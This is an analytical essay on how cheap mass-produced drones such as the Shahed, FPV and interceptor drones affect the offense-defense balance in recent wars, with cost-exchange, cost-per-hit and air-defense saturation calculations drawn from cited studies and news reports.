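# Cheap mass-produced drones and the balance between attack and defense in recent wars

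## Cheap drones and the offense-defense balance: the background

Militaries have flown drones, which are aircraft with no crew aboard, for decades, mostly in small numbers and at considerable expense. Since about 2020, drones that cost from a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of dollars have spread through the world's wars. They can hit a particular vehicle or building, and factories make them in enormous quantities. Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, most of them small ones for the front line (Zagorodnyuk 2026, *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*). Analysts disagree about whether these drones help the attacker or the defender, partly because they group together wars in which the attackers had different goals and used different kinds of drones.

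### The four wars

Azerbaijan fought Armenia and the Armenian forces of Nagorno-Karabakh from 27 September to 10 November 2020. Nagorno-Karabakh lies inside Azerbaijan's recognized borders, but ethnic Armenians had governed it since the 1990s. By the end of the war, Azerbaijan had won back much of the land it lost in that decade.

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the war continues. Ukraine fired almost 1,200 drones at Russian targets in one November night, according to PBS News' *Ukraine fires nearly 1,200 drones at Russia* (2026). Russia sent 127 drones at Ukraine on the night before 6 December, 54 of them jet-powered, according to Culverwell's *Russian attacks kill 13 and injure 62 over past day* (2026).

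In November 2023 the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern and western Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea. They soon also attacked the American and allied warships that came to protect those ships. They used Iran's Shahed-136 drone and their own derivatives of it, and the campaign cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars, according to War on the Rocks.

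The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. An interim deal was failing by mid-July, when the US reimposed a blockade on Iranian ports over attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran’s attacks on ships* (2026). Late that month, *US-Iran conflict*, by Borbon, Pavithran and Menon, described an apparent pause in American strikes while Oman mediated.

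### What the balance measures

The offense-defense balance is, roughly, how easy it is to attack compared with defending. As Garfinkel and Dafoe explain in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), the political scientist Robert Jervis described it in two ways in 1978. The first is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second is whether a state gains by striking first. Most later writers kept the spending comparison and treated first-strike advantage as a separate idea.

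In 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, expressed the offense-defense balance as the ratio of what an attacker must spend to win to what the defender has spent. If a state must invest $3 million in its forces to beat a defender who has invested $1 million, the balance is 3:1. A high number means a strong defense, which is a little confusing, and Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, concedes that "defense-offense balance" would be more precise. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, use nearly the same ratio, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

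These definitions differ in a way that matters once weapons come in thousands. If 3:1 is a fixed property of the technology, then $6 million beats $2 million just as $3 million beats $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe see no reason to assume so, and they note that Glaser and Kaufmann's wording avoids the assumption, since it sets the ratio at whatever level the defender has actually reached. They also object to treating victory as a yes-or-no matter that spending settles with certainty. Their own version starts from a function that gives the success an attacker can expect, $S$, from what the attacker invests, $A$, and what the defender invests, $D$:

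$$E[S] = F(A, D)$$

They then pick a level of success $S^*$, find the smallest attacking investment that would achieve it, and divide the defender's investment by that amount:

$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A, D) = S^*\}}$$

Garfinkel and Dafoe turned the fraction upside down so that a bigger number means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones's example comes out as one third.

What $S$ measures depends on the attacker's aim. For an invasion, Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest, it could be the area captured, the economic value of that area, or simply whether the attack succeeded. For a bombing campaign it might be the share of a country's power stations out of action, and for a blockade the share of ships that turn back. With the same two budgets, the balance can easily favor the attacker on one measure and the defender on another. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense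 balance, relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. They observe that most discussion of how "the" balance has changed through history is about European states trying to capture territory. Lynn-Jones had come to a similar view by 2001 and urged scholars to stop trying to define a single balance.

Three attacker aims matter in the wars since 2020. The attacker may want to take land, as Azerbaijan did in 2020 and as Russia does along the front in Ukraine. It may want to destroy targets far behind the front, such as refineries, air bases and radars, as Russia and Ukraine do to each other and Iran did across the Gulf. Or it may want to close a sea lane, which takes much less than sinking every ship, because owners and insurers stay away once the risk gets high enough. "Attacker" here means whoever is pursuing one of these aims. Ukraine is defending itself in the war overall,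 but on the night it sent almost 1,200 drones into Russia, it was the attacker and Russia's air defense crews were the defenders.

The offense-defense balance is easy to confuse with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what a defender spends to stop one weapon divided by what that weapon cost the attacker. A high cost-exchange ratio is bad for the defender, whereas a high Lynn-Jones ratio is good. The cost-exchange ratio also covers only a single shot. A defender can spend more than the attacker on every interception and still keep the attacker from getting what it wanted from the campaign, as long as the defender's money and missiles last.

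Nobody has measured an offense-defense balance directly, but Lynn-Jones sketched a way to do it. Each year the US Army would stage a battle at its training center at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on any conventional weapons at current prices, and the attacking commander would get more and more money until the attackers won, say, 70 or 90 percent of the time. The sum they needed would be the balance for that year. The exercise would hold skill, terrain and morale steady while technology and prices changed. In real wars all of these vary, so a result from Nagorno-Karabakh or the Red Sea reflects the people and the geography as well as the drones. Because of this problem, some scholars doubt that the concept is sound, and Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still treats it as an open question whether a meaningful balance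 exists that substantially affects how likely and how severe wars are.

### The machines

Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, argue that the word "drone" now covers too much to be useful. They propose classifying drones by the older weapon each one replaces or supplements and by how serious its loss would be. "Attritable" systems, at one end of their scale, are cheap, narrow in function and easy to replace, while "exquisite" systems, at the other end, take a lot of money, production time and training to replace. Five classes of drone account for most of what has happened in these wars.

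| Class | Example | Rough price | Reach | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reusable drone | Bayraktar TB2 (Turkey) | Millions of dollars | A few hundred km from its ground station | Watches for hours, fires small guided weapons, flies home |
| Loitering munition | Harop (Israel), Lancet (Russia) | Tens of thousands of dollars, often far more | Tens to hundreds of km | Circles until a target turns up, then dives on it |
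| One-way attack drone | Shahed-136 (Iran), Geran-2 (Russia) | $20,000 to $50,000, per Horowitz and Kahn | Up to 2,000 km | Hits fixed targets far behind the front |
| FPV (first-person-view) drone | Many small makers | Hundreds of dollars | Usually 10 to 20 km | Hits vehicles, guns and individual soldiers |
| Interceptor drone | Sting (Ukraine) | A few thousand dollars | Tens of km | Chases and destroys other drones |

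The TB2 costs perhaps a hundred times as much as a Shahed, which costs perhaps a hundred times as much as an FPV drone. It is still cheaper than a fighter jet or an attack helicopter, and no pilot is lost when one is shot down, but no army can afford to lose hundreds of them. Horowitz and Kahn compare drones of this size to surveillance planes, helicopters and close-support aircraft, and say they suit operations against opponents without sophisticated air defenses. The TB2 made its name in Nagorno-Karabakh, which people cite as the first victory of cheap drones, but it is cheap only by the standards of an air force.

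One-way attack drones fill the same role as cruise missiles or long-range artillery. They are slow, though jet-powered models are less so, and they lack a good cruise missile's countermeasures, so they tend to get through by flying low or arriving in large numbers. Russia has also used them to wear down air defenses before firing more sophisticated missiles. Russia builds the Iranian Shahed as the Geran-2, and American engineers reverse-engineered it to make LUCAS, a drone that the Pentagon pushed through procurement in eighteen months and first used in the opening strikes on Iran.

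The classes overlap. Horowitz and Kahn themselves call LUCAS a "one-way attack loitering munition", though an ordinary Shahed flies to a point and explodes there without loitering. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, describes a newer group of "mid-strike" drones that reach supply hubs, command posts and air defenses roughly 30 to 300 kilometers past the front. All attack drones need something to find their targets, and in Ukraine small surveillance quadcopters do much of that work. Software called Delta merges their reports with data from satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers, and Zagorodnyuk argues that a drone's apparent precision often comes from this whole system.

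### Who steers

Drones can be cheap without being autonomous, and most drones in these wars have had little autonomy. A drone's autonomy can be judged by which tasks a person performs and when that person stops controlling it.

A remote pilot steers the drone throughout its flight using the view from its camera, and can chase a moving truck or give up on a bad target. An enemy can cut off that view by jamming the radio signal, so some FPV drones send the signal through a fiber-optic cable that trails behind them. Zagorodnyuk considers Russia especially active in that area.

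When a drone flies to preset coordinates, a person chooses the target before launch and an autopilot steers the drone there. It needs no radio link, so it can fly very long distances. However, it can hit only stationary targets, and an enemy can still jam or fake the satellite signals it uses to navigate.

Terminal guidance falls between manual piloting and full autonomy, and a person still chooses the target. The pilot flies the drone close and marks the target on a screen, then software keeps the drone aimed at it during the final approach, even if the link to the pilot drops.

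With machine selection of targets, software searches an area, compares sensor data with a description of the kind of thing to attack, and attacks without a person choosing the particular object. US Defense Department policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

The common types mostly fall into the first two groups. A crew on the ground flies the TB2 and decides when it fires. Pilots steer FPV drones and, for the most part, interceptor drones by hand, though a growing number of both have terminal guidance. The basic Shahed flies to preset coordinates. Loitering munitions vary. An operator normally watches the Harop's camera and approves the target, but the Harop can also home in on a radar's emissions by itself.

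Weapons could select their own targets, in a limited sense, well before drones became cheap. Israel was already exporting the Harpy, an expensive predecessor of the Harop, in the 1990s. The Harpy searches for radar signals and dives on the transmitter without a person choosing which one.

Human pilots have controlled drones over surprisingly long distances in the past year. Russian pilots used Starlink, the commercial satellite internet service, to fly long-range drones live at distances that Zagorodnyuk associates with strategic weapons. Ukraine managed to restrict this use in February 2026. Zagorodnyuk concludes that such drones are more than cheap cruise missiles, since a pilot can look around and switch targets on the way. In the same April 2026 article, Zagorodnyuk writes that "autonomy supplements human judgment more often than it replaces it" and calls fully autonomous weapons immature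 and often disappointing in battle.

### How precision became cheap

Germany's V-1 flying bomb of 1944 flew to a preset point without a pilot, and in that narrow sense it was about as autonomous as a Shahed. But its crews could not aim at anything much smaller than London. Guidance has since become more accurate, and then accurate guidance became cheaper.

Weapons became accurate decades before they became cheap. Soviet planners in the 1980s thought precision weapons might matter as much as nuclear weapons had, according to a study that The Republic of Agora (2024) republished, and the United States built much of its Cold War strategy around them. The weapons were so expensive and complicated that commanders had to ration them, and deciding which targets justified one became a central part of planning an operation. Western armies concluded that a few accurate weapons could replace many inaccurate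 ones, so they cut their forces and stockpiles.

Civilian industry then brought the price down, mostly unintentionally. The US government stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and a receiver now costs a few dollars. Phone makers drove down the price of cameras, motion sensors and processors, and hobbyists and the makers of camera drones did the same for small electric motors, batteries and flight controllers. Zagorodnyuk credits simpler components, open-source software and short redesign cycles with giving many people capabilities that once required the resources of a state. Ukraine began by converting Chinese-made drones, and it still deliberately keeps many of its designs simple, using commercial parts that workers can assemble quickly. Russia said in 2026 that it aimed to build up to 1,000 Geran-2s a day, while Lockheed Martin, according to Horowitz and Kahn,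 hopes to reach about 500 of its most advanced anti-ship missiles a year.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, calls the result "precise mass", meaning the use of accurate, low-cost, increasingly autonomous weapons in large numbers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he traces it to artificial intelligence and autonomy, the spread of precision guidance that is now about fifty years old, and commercial manufacturing. Precision guidance and commercial manufacturing explain most of what has happened so far. Autonomy has contributed least, if Zagorodnyuk is right about how much of the work people still do. Horowitz and Kahn write that a Shahed will hit its target unless someone shoots it down, but this slightly overstates its precision, since electronic warfare sends many drones off course.

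Some skeptics doubt that cheap drones are transformative. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, they argue that drones only copy what advanced militaries could already do, and that most states still can't obtain the sophisticated ones. The analysis itself cites Ukraine as evidence that drones are transformative, but with the caveat that a low price is worth little unless an army can field, replace and modify the weapons quickly.

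The older theory allows for this sort of change. Lynn-Jones pointed out in 2001 that a civilian invention can shift the balance by making an existing weapon cheaper. If tanks favor the attacker, for example, cheaper tanks favor the attacker more. This reasoning is hard to apply to drones because an FPV drone doesn't clearly favor either side; it can clear the way for an assault or stop one. The motors, cameras and chips that make attack drones cheap also go into interceptor drones, so falling prices have cut the defender's costs too, though later.

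## What it costs to attack and what it costs to stop an attack

Horowitz and Kahn compare the $35,000 price of an Iranian drone with the roughly $4 million price of the missile that shoots it down. The missile belongs to Patriot, an American air defense system that can also stop aircraft and ballistic missiles. Comparisons like this one are cost-exchange ratios. If a defender fires $n$ interceptors for each drone it destroys, each interceptor costs $P_i$ and the drone costs $P_d$, then

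$$\text{cost-exchange ratio} = \frac{n \times P_i}{P_d}$$

A Patriot missile costs about 114 times as much as the Shahed drone it shoots down. The Coyote, a small missile that Raytheon builds to destroy drones, costs about $125,000, or about 3.6 times as much as a Shahed. Interceptor drones cost less than the Shaheds they destroy. The US Army ordered 13,000 Merops interceptors for the war with Iran at about $15,000 each, according to Unmanned Aerial's *The Economics of Shooting Down a Drone With Another Drone*. Ukraine's Sting interceptor costs about $2,100, according to DroneXL (2026), or about 6% of the price of a Shahed.

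Crews often fire more than one interceptor at a target, and each extra shot adds the full price of another missile. Typical doctrine calls for two or three interceptors per incoming target, Fortune (2026) reported on the first day of the Iran war. A senior Ukrainian air force officer told The Times, in remarks relayed by the Kyiv Post, of being astonished by reports that Gulf crews were firing as many as eight Patriot missiles at a single target, sometimes a cheap drone. Eight Patriots cost more than 900 times as much as one $35,000 drone. Ukrainian crews typically use one or two missiles, even against ballistic missiles.

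| Interceptor | Price per shot | Ratio, one shot per kill | Ratio, two shots per kill | One shot, if the drone costs $20,000 | One shot, if the drone costs $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 | 229 | 200 | 50 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Sting | $2,100 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The number of missiles used per kill depends on how a crew fires as well as on how good the missile is. If each missile has an 80 percent chance of hitting, a crew that fires one, watches, and fires again only after a miss will use an average of 1.25 missiles per kill. A crew that always fires two together will use about 2.1, but it will stop 96 percent of targets without needing time for a second try. A bad cost ratio may therefore partly reflect crews firing extra missiles to reduce the risk of a miss.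 Misses matter less with the Sting, because a crew could lose sixteen of them on one $35,000 drone and still spend less than the attacker did.

At the prices in the US Army's budget request for fiscal year 2027, the two ratios rise slightly, to about 125 for the Patriot missile and 4 for the Coyote. The request includes $12.2 billion for 2,798 of the newest Patriot missiles, the PAC-3 MSE, or about $4.4 million each, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army reveals major missile air defense build-up in FY2027 budget*. A sale of 500 to Ukraine works out at $4.2 million each, based on the total in Mukhina (2026), *Why Ukraine’s new Patriot deal won’t solve its biggest air defense problem*. The Army also requested $111 million for 800 Coyotes, or about $139,000 each, according to GovCon Wire's *5 Highlights From the Army’s Massive FY 2027 C-sUAS Request*. The earlier price of $125,000 matches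 an older contract for 600 Coyotes at $75 million, reported in Defense Daily's *Army Awards RTX $75 Million Rapid Acquisition Deal For 600 Coyote Interceptors*.

Cheaper missiles are on the way, but they won't be very cheap. Lockheed Martin's *PAC-3* page advertises a new Patriot missile, the PAC-3 ACE, at less than half the cost of the MSE. At half the MSE's cost, a missile would still cost about 60 times as much as a $35,000 drone. Breaking Defense's *Army launches search for counter-drone missile priced under $150K* (2026) reports that in August the Army asked companies for a faster, longer-range missile that fits the Coyote's launcher, with a price ceiling of $150,000.

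A country under attack uses a mix of weapons, so its overall cost ratio can differ greatly from the headline figure. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United Arab Emirates spent $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran had spent on the Shaheds it shot down, according to IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles*. That ratio still heavily favors Iran, but it is about a fifth of the ratio for Patriots alone.

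### What a Shahed costs

The estimate of $35,000 per drone comes from *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The study cites an Israeli missile expert who estimated $20,000 to $30,000 in January 2023, Forbes Ukraine, which used $50,000, and a British analyst who inspected the parts of a captured drone and estimated closer to $80,000. CSIS took the midpoint between $20,000 and $50,000 and considered this conservatively high, because Russia was by then building the drones in bulk with Chinese parts and leaving out whatever it could. For example, one drone that Ukraine shot down had an engine with no starter or flywheel.

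Other evidence suggests that the Shahed costs more. Hackers released what they said were files from an Iranian front company. The War Zone's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?* lists the prices in them but warns that nobody had confirmed the files were authentic. According to the files, Iran first asked Russia for $375,000 per drone and came down to $193,000 for an order of 6,000. The projected cost once Russia made nearly everything itself was $48,800. The War Zone also cites a Ukrainian outlet, Defense Express, which doubted the $20,000 estimate because the German engine that Iran copied sells for $12,000 to $17,000 alone. Ukrainian military intelligence later put the cost of a Russian-made Shahed at about $70,000, according to United24 Media's *From 300K to 70K*.

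The highest and lowest of these figures partly measure different things. The $193,000 price included the technology and know-how for a Russian production line, while $48,800 is roughly what one more drone would cost once Russia had the factory. The cost of one more drone is the better figure for judging how long Russia can keep launching them. The defender's costs should then be counted the same way, leaving out the money already spent on developing the Patriot.

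Shooting down a drone with a Patriot missile is a poor trade at every estimated drone price. Even if the drone costs $193,000, the missile costs about 21 times as much. The uncertainty about the drone's price matters much more for the Coyote, which costs six times as much as a $20,000 drone but less than a $193,000 one.

Drone prices have also risen in Ukraine, where the $35,000 drone is no longer typical. In the week ending 4 December, over two-thirds of Russia's drones had jet engines (Vivdych, 2026, *A missile designed to be cheap and aimed at jet-powered Geran drones*). Quwa's *Russia’s Jet Loitering Munition Output Has Overtaken Its Piston Inventory* puts the price of the jet-powered Geran-4 at over $100,000, about twice that of the Geran-2. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) cites estimates that the new models cost several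 times as much as the old ones.

Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save*, puts the cost of stopping one jet-powered Geran at $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon. The 40-to-1 ratio between $4 million and $100,000 isn't good news for Ukraine, because machine guns and many of the cheaper interceptor drones can't catch a jet. The ratio for a cheap interceptor is useful only if the interceptor can reach the target.

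### What the price of a shot leaves out

In *The Hidden Cost of a Missile*, US Air Force analyst Erik Schuh (2025) points out that a missile's price is only part of what an interception costs. The US Navy's SM-2 and SM-6 missiles cost about $2.2 million and $4.3 million, but firing one also requires a destroyer, a trained crew, fuel, maintenance and supply ships. Schuh proposes comparing the options open to a commander and counting only the costs that differ between them, instead of charging all of these costs to a single shot. The comparison would include a radar that only one option needs, but not a satellite link that every option uses.

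Cheap interceptors can look much cheaper than they are, because they don't work without something to find the target, and their price leaves that out. The US Army's 2027 budget request includes $111 million for Coyote missiles and $202 million for expeditionary and mobile sensors for its anti-drone units. The two sums aren't directly comparable, since the sensors last for years and the missiles don't.

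Labor can be the largest hidden cost. Early on, Ukraine countered the Shahed by driving heavy machine guns and searchlights into its path, and the bullets cost very little. But Jack Watling's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, reports that these teams absorbed some 50,000 people. If each person cost Ukraine $10,000 a year, which is a rough guess, the teams cost $500 million a year. Russia was then launching about 6,500 attack drones annually, so the teams would have cost about $77,000 per drone launched, excluding ammunition, which is more than twice the $35,000 estimate for the drone itself.

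Attackers also pay for launch crews, trucks and the intelligence work of choosing targets. Figures for these costs are harder to find, and the popular comparisons leave them out.

### What it costs to hit something

The CSIS team used a different measure to judge whether Shaheds were a good buy for Russia. Its data came from Ukrainian air force reports that Petro Ivaniuk had compiled from social media. They covered more than 19,000 Russian missiles and drones from 28 September 2022 to 28 December 2024, including over 14,700 one-way attack drones. About 90 percent of the Shaheds failed to reach a target, because Ukraine shot them down or sent them off course, or because they failed in some other way.

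A cost-exchange ratio would have required knowing what stopped each drone. Ukraine might have used an expensive missile, a burst of machine-gun fire or a false satellite signal, and the reports weren't specific enough to tell. So the team calculated what Russia spent for each target it struck. If $f$ is the share of weapons that fail,

$$\text{cost per target struck} = \frac{P_d}{1 - f} = \frac{\$35{,}000}{1 - 0.9} = \$350{,}000$$

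Russia's best missile by this measure was probably the Kh-22, a heavy cruise missile launched from bombers. It got through almost 95 percent of the time, but it is so expensive that each hit cost around $1 million. Russia could lose nine out of ten Shaheds and still pay only about a third as much per hit.

This result holds despite uncertainty about the Shahed's price, since even at $80,000 per drone, each target hit would cost $800,000. It depends more on the failure rate. Ukraine intercepted 77 percent of Gerans in February 2024 and 97 percent that May, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. If all the others reached a target, a hit cost Russia about $150,000 in February and almost $1.2 million in May, when the Kh-22 would have cost less per hit. When most drones already fail, a small rise in the interception rate increases the attacker's cost per hit sharply. Going from 90 to 95 percent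 doubles it, while going from 50 to 55 percent adds only about a tenth.

A Shahed also does less damage per hit than a Kh-22, since the standard drone carries about 110 pounds of payload and the missile around 2,200. Matching the payload of one Kh-22 takes twenty Shaheds that reach their targets, at a total cost of about $7 million, so the CSIS team found missiles much more efficient per pound delivered. The difference matters when the target is a bridge or a bunker, but hardly at all when it is a transformer or a parked aircraft, which 110 pounds can wreck. Russia has since fitted some Gerans with warheads of about 200 pounds or more.

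Decoys, however, inflate the CSIS estimate of the cost per target hit. The Ukrainian reports counted Shaheds together with the cheaper lookalikes that Russia sends to distract defenders, so CSIS priced some decoys as real weapons. Decoys made up roughly a third of Russian mass attacks by early 2026, according to Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026). If the share was the same in the CSIS data, every hundred drones included about 67 real ones and hit ten targets, which works out to about $235,000 per target plus the cost of the decoys.

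The same arithmetic helps explain why Russia now pays more for jets. *Infrastructure mission kill* (2026), by the think tank EPIK, gives a price of around $100,000 for a Geran-4 and reports that Ukraine stops about 60 percent of them, against 85 to 90 percent of the older types. Each Geran-4 that gets through therefore costs Russia about $250,000. Each Geran-2 that gets through costs about $330,000 to $500,000 if the drone's price is $50,000, which fits Quwa's comparison. If the price is $35,000, the range falls to $230,000 to $350,000, and the jet's advantage mostly disappears. *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Ukraine's interception rate against jet attacks has sometimes reached 80 percent. If Ukraine could do that every night, each Geran-4 that got through would cost $500,000, and Russia would have gained little or nothing by switching.

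### The value of what is defended

Wes Rumbaugh, who studies missile defense at CSIS, thinks it is often wrong to compare an interceptor's cost with the drone's. His *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* responds to headlines about the US Navy firing $2 million missiles at $2,000 Houthi drones. The Navy was protecting merchant ships, its own destroyers and the people on them, so the missile's cost should be weighed against the harm the drone would have done to them.

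Rumbaugh doesn't put this into a formula, but it is easy to write one. Let $V$ be the damage the drone would do if it hit, $h$ the chance that it would hit if nobody fired, and $k$ the chance that the defender's shots stop it. Firing pays when

$$n \times P_i < h \times k \times V$$

This condition does not include the price of the drone. Suppose a drone heading for an electrical substation has a 50 percent chance of hitting, and a hit would do $20 million of damage. A Patriot missile with a 90 percent chance of success prevents $9 million of expected damage, so it is worth its $4 million price even though it costs 114 times as much as the drone. If the drone is heading for a $100,000 warehouse, the same missile prevents only $45,000 of expected damage and is not worth firing. Defenders do make choices like this. Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defense officer, notes in Modern War Institute's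 *The Indispensable Interceptor* that when Iran fired two hundred ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024, Israel deliberately let some of the less dangerous ones through to save interceptors.

A shot can be worth taking even when a better one is available. Suppose a Coyote would stop the drone on its way to the substation 70 percent of the time. It would prevent $7 million of damage for $125,000. A Patriot would prevent another $2 million of damage but cost another $3.9 million, so a crew that has a Coyote should use it. But if the drone could sink a $2.5 billion destroyer, the extra 20 percentage points would be worth $250 million, which easily justifies the more expensive missile. Rumbaugh illustrates the risk of relying on a cheaper weapon with the destroyer USS *Gravely*, whose crew shot down a cruise missile with a rapid-fire gun. The rounds probably cost less than the cruise missile,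 but the crew had let it come within a mile of the ship.

On 9 January 2024, American and British forces used about $17 million of munitions against 24 Houthi missiles and drones. In *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, Aaron Shiffer (2024), a US Navy commander, compares this with the value of a $60 million tanker carrying $60 million of oil. The ship and cargo are worth about 7 times as much as the munitions (the article prints 9.4). This comparison assumes that, without the defense, the Houthis would certainly have destroyed a loaded tanker that day, but the munitions were worth their cost if the chance of such a loss was more than about 14 percent.

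Shiffer's larger ratios are less convincing. One of them, 588 to 1, comes from comparing the same $17 million with the $10 billion that a day's closure of the Suez route might cost the world. More than half of the shipping had already gone around Africa despite the defense, so one day's missiles can't be credited with keeping the whole route open. The value of what is being defended is a better basis for the decision than the price of the drone, but it is much easier to inflate. Rumbaugh admits that it is hard to put a dollar value on freedom of navigation and Ukraine's sovereignty.

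### When every shot is worth it and the defense is still too expensive

The exchange ratio matters again when attacks continue for months. Russia aims to build up to 1,000 Geran-2s a day, which would cost it about $35 million a day at the CSIS price. If it launched all of them and each would do $5 million of damage unless stopped, a $4 million Patriot missile that never missed would be worth firing every time. But firing one at every drone would cost the defender $4 billion a day, or about $1.5 trillion a year, and would use up the entire 2027 American order before the end of the third day. Coyotes would cost about $46 billion a year. Stings would cost under $4 billion a year even if crews used five for each kill, less than a third of what Russia would spend on the drones.

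Few countries face anything like 1,000 drones a day, but the problem appears at much smaller scales because each interceptor can be used only once. Firing a Patriot at a Shahed may leave a country unable to stop a ballistic missile later. During one large Russian attack in the summer of 2026, Ukraine shot down just one ballistic missile because it had no Patriot interceptors left, according to a Zelenskyy statement quoted in Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026). An analysis of the UAE's defense in Outside the Beltway's *The Logistics of Massive Air Defense* accepts that the country had to intercept Iran's drones but calls the result a strategic trap, since it can't replace the missiles nearly as fast as Iran can replace the Shaheds.

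A rich defender can sustain a bad cost ratio for longer than a poor one. By Grieco's figures, the UAE could in principle keep defending itself if it was willing to spend $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent on drones. That works only against a small campaign, and only if there are missiles to buy.

Rumbaugh writes that the United States can't afford to "play catch" with every Houthi missile over the long term, and that air defenses buy time to end the threat some other way. Mitchell agrees that using Patriots on $500 drones is unsustainable, but worries that armies fixated on price will buy too few of the interceptors that can stop ballistic missiles. Those interceptors have no cheap substitute. *The costs and failures of air defence in the Iran conflict* (2026), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, recommends that Europe buy cheap interceptors in large quantities and strike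 the factories and stockpiles that the drones come from. Horowitz and Kahn see the cost-exchange ratio as one reason the United States made Iran's launch sites such a high priority, since a drone that is never launched doesn't have to be intercepted.

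## How numbers wear down an air defense

Saturation means sending more weapons at once than a defense can detect, track or shoot at. It can happen even to a well-funded defender with thousands of interceptors in depots elsewhere. Over a few hours, a defense's capacity depends on the attention of its radar operators, the number of targets its weapons can engage at the same time, the ammunition in its launchers and the endurance of its crews.

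Analysts also use "saturation" to describe slow attrition. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* applies the word to Russia's nightly Shahed attacks, and much of the paper covers how these attacks use up Ukraine's interceptors and tire its people over months, whether or not any single night overwhelms the defense. More launchers and radars help a defender against one huge attack, but withstanding a long campaign requires producing more interceptors.

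### What runs out during an attack

Before firing, an air defense crew has to notice a radar contact, work out whether it is a drone, a decoy or a friendly aircraft, and decide whether it matters more than the other contacts. *UAV Saturation and Air Defense Adaptation* (Rázusová, 2026) treats detecting, classifying, prioritizing and engaging targets as separate steps, and an attack can overload any of them. A decoy with no warhead takes up as much of an operator's attention as a real drone until someone can tell them apart.

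The next limit is how many targets a weapon can engage in the time available. Suppose a launcher can guide only one missile at a time, and each engagement takes 40 seconds, including finding the next target. A propeller-driven Shahed flying at about 180 km/h takes 400 seconds to cross 20 km of airspace within the launcher's range, so the crew can engage ten that arrive together. A jet-powered drone at 600 km/h, the top speed CSIS gives for the Geran-3, crosses in 120 seconds, which leaves time for only three. Any additional drones get past, even if every missile hits and the crew has plenty left. Doubling the number of launchers doubles the limit, but only if the drones pass within range of all of them.

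Crews also run out of ammunition faster when they are short of time, because they can't wait to see whether one shot worked before firing the next. Atkinson and Kress, in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, show how many interceptors each check saves. If a crew will spend up to three interceptors on each threat, and each has a 70 percent chance of hitting, then 2.7 percent of threats survive all three. With time to check after every shot, the crew uses an average of 1.39 interceptors per threat. With time for only one check, it does best to fire one interceptor, then two more if the first misses, for an average of 1.6. With no time to check, it has to fire all three at once.

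Atkinson and Kress assume a stock of 100 interceptors, which they consider typical for an American warship. That stock would last for about 72 threats if the crew could always check whether a shot had hit before firing again, and for 33 if it never could. Most of the saving comes from the first check, so they suggest that defenders invest in the radars and command systems that make one check possible, and worry less about getting a second. An attacker can leave less time for checks by bunching its drones together or launching from closer in, although a closer launch site is easier to find and attack.

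Jamming doesn't use up interceptors, and Atkinson and Kress treat it as effectively unlimited. But it can still lead a crew to waste interceptors, because a drone that has lost its navigation may keep flying for a while. A crew that doesn't realize the drone has been jammed will fire at it even though it wasn't going to hit anything.

An empty launcher is useless until somebody reloads it, even if the depot is full. Crews also wear out, though more slowly. A CSIS study found that the previous seven months included no three-day stretch without a Shahed launch, and that three-quarters of the launches came on consecutive days.

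### Counting the drones that get through

A simple model from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress gives a feel for the numbers. Garfinkel and Dafoe use it for missiles attacking a warship, but it works equally well for drones. The expected number of hits is

$$E[S] = Q \times A \times (1-P)^{D/A}$$

where $A$ is the number of attacking weapons, $D$ is the number of interceptors, $P$ is the chance that an interceptor destroys the weapon it is aimed at, and $Q$ is the chance that a weapon hits its target if nothing destroys it first. The defender divides its interceptors evenly, so each attacking weapon meets $D/A$ of them and survives only if they all miss.

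If interceptors work 80 percent of the time ($P = 0.8$) and every surviving drone hits ($Q = 1$), ten drones against ten interceptors produce 2 hits, and a hundred against a hundred produce 20.

The formula needs $D/A$ to be a whole number, because an interceptor can't be split between drones. With 200 drones and 100 interceptors, it would give about 89 hits, which is too few. One hundred drones each face one interceptor, and on average 20 of them survive. The other 100 face none, so the expected total is 120 hits. Atkinson and Kress reach the same answer by calculating kills. When attackers outnumber the stock of interceptors and the crew never fires two together at one target, the expected number of kills is the stock times $P$. Here that is 80, which leaves 120 hits.

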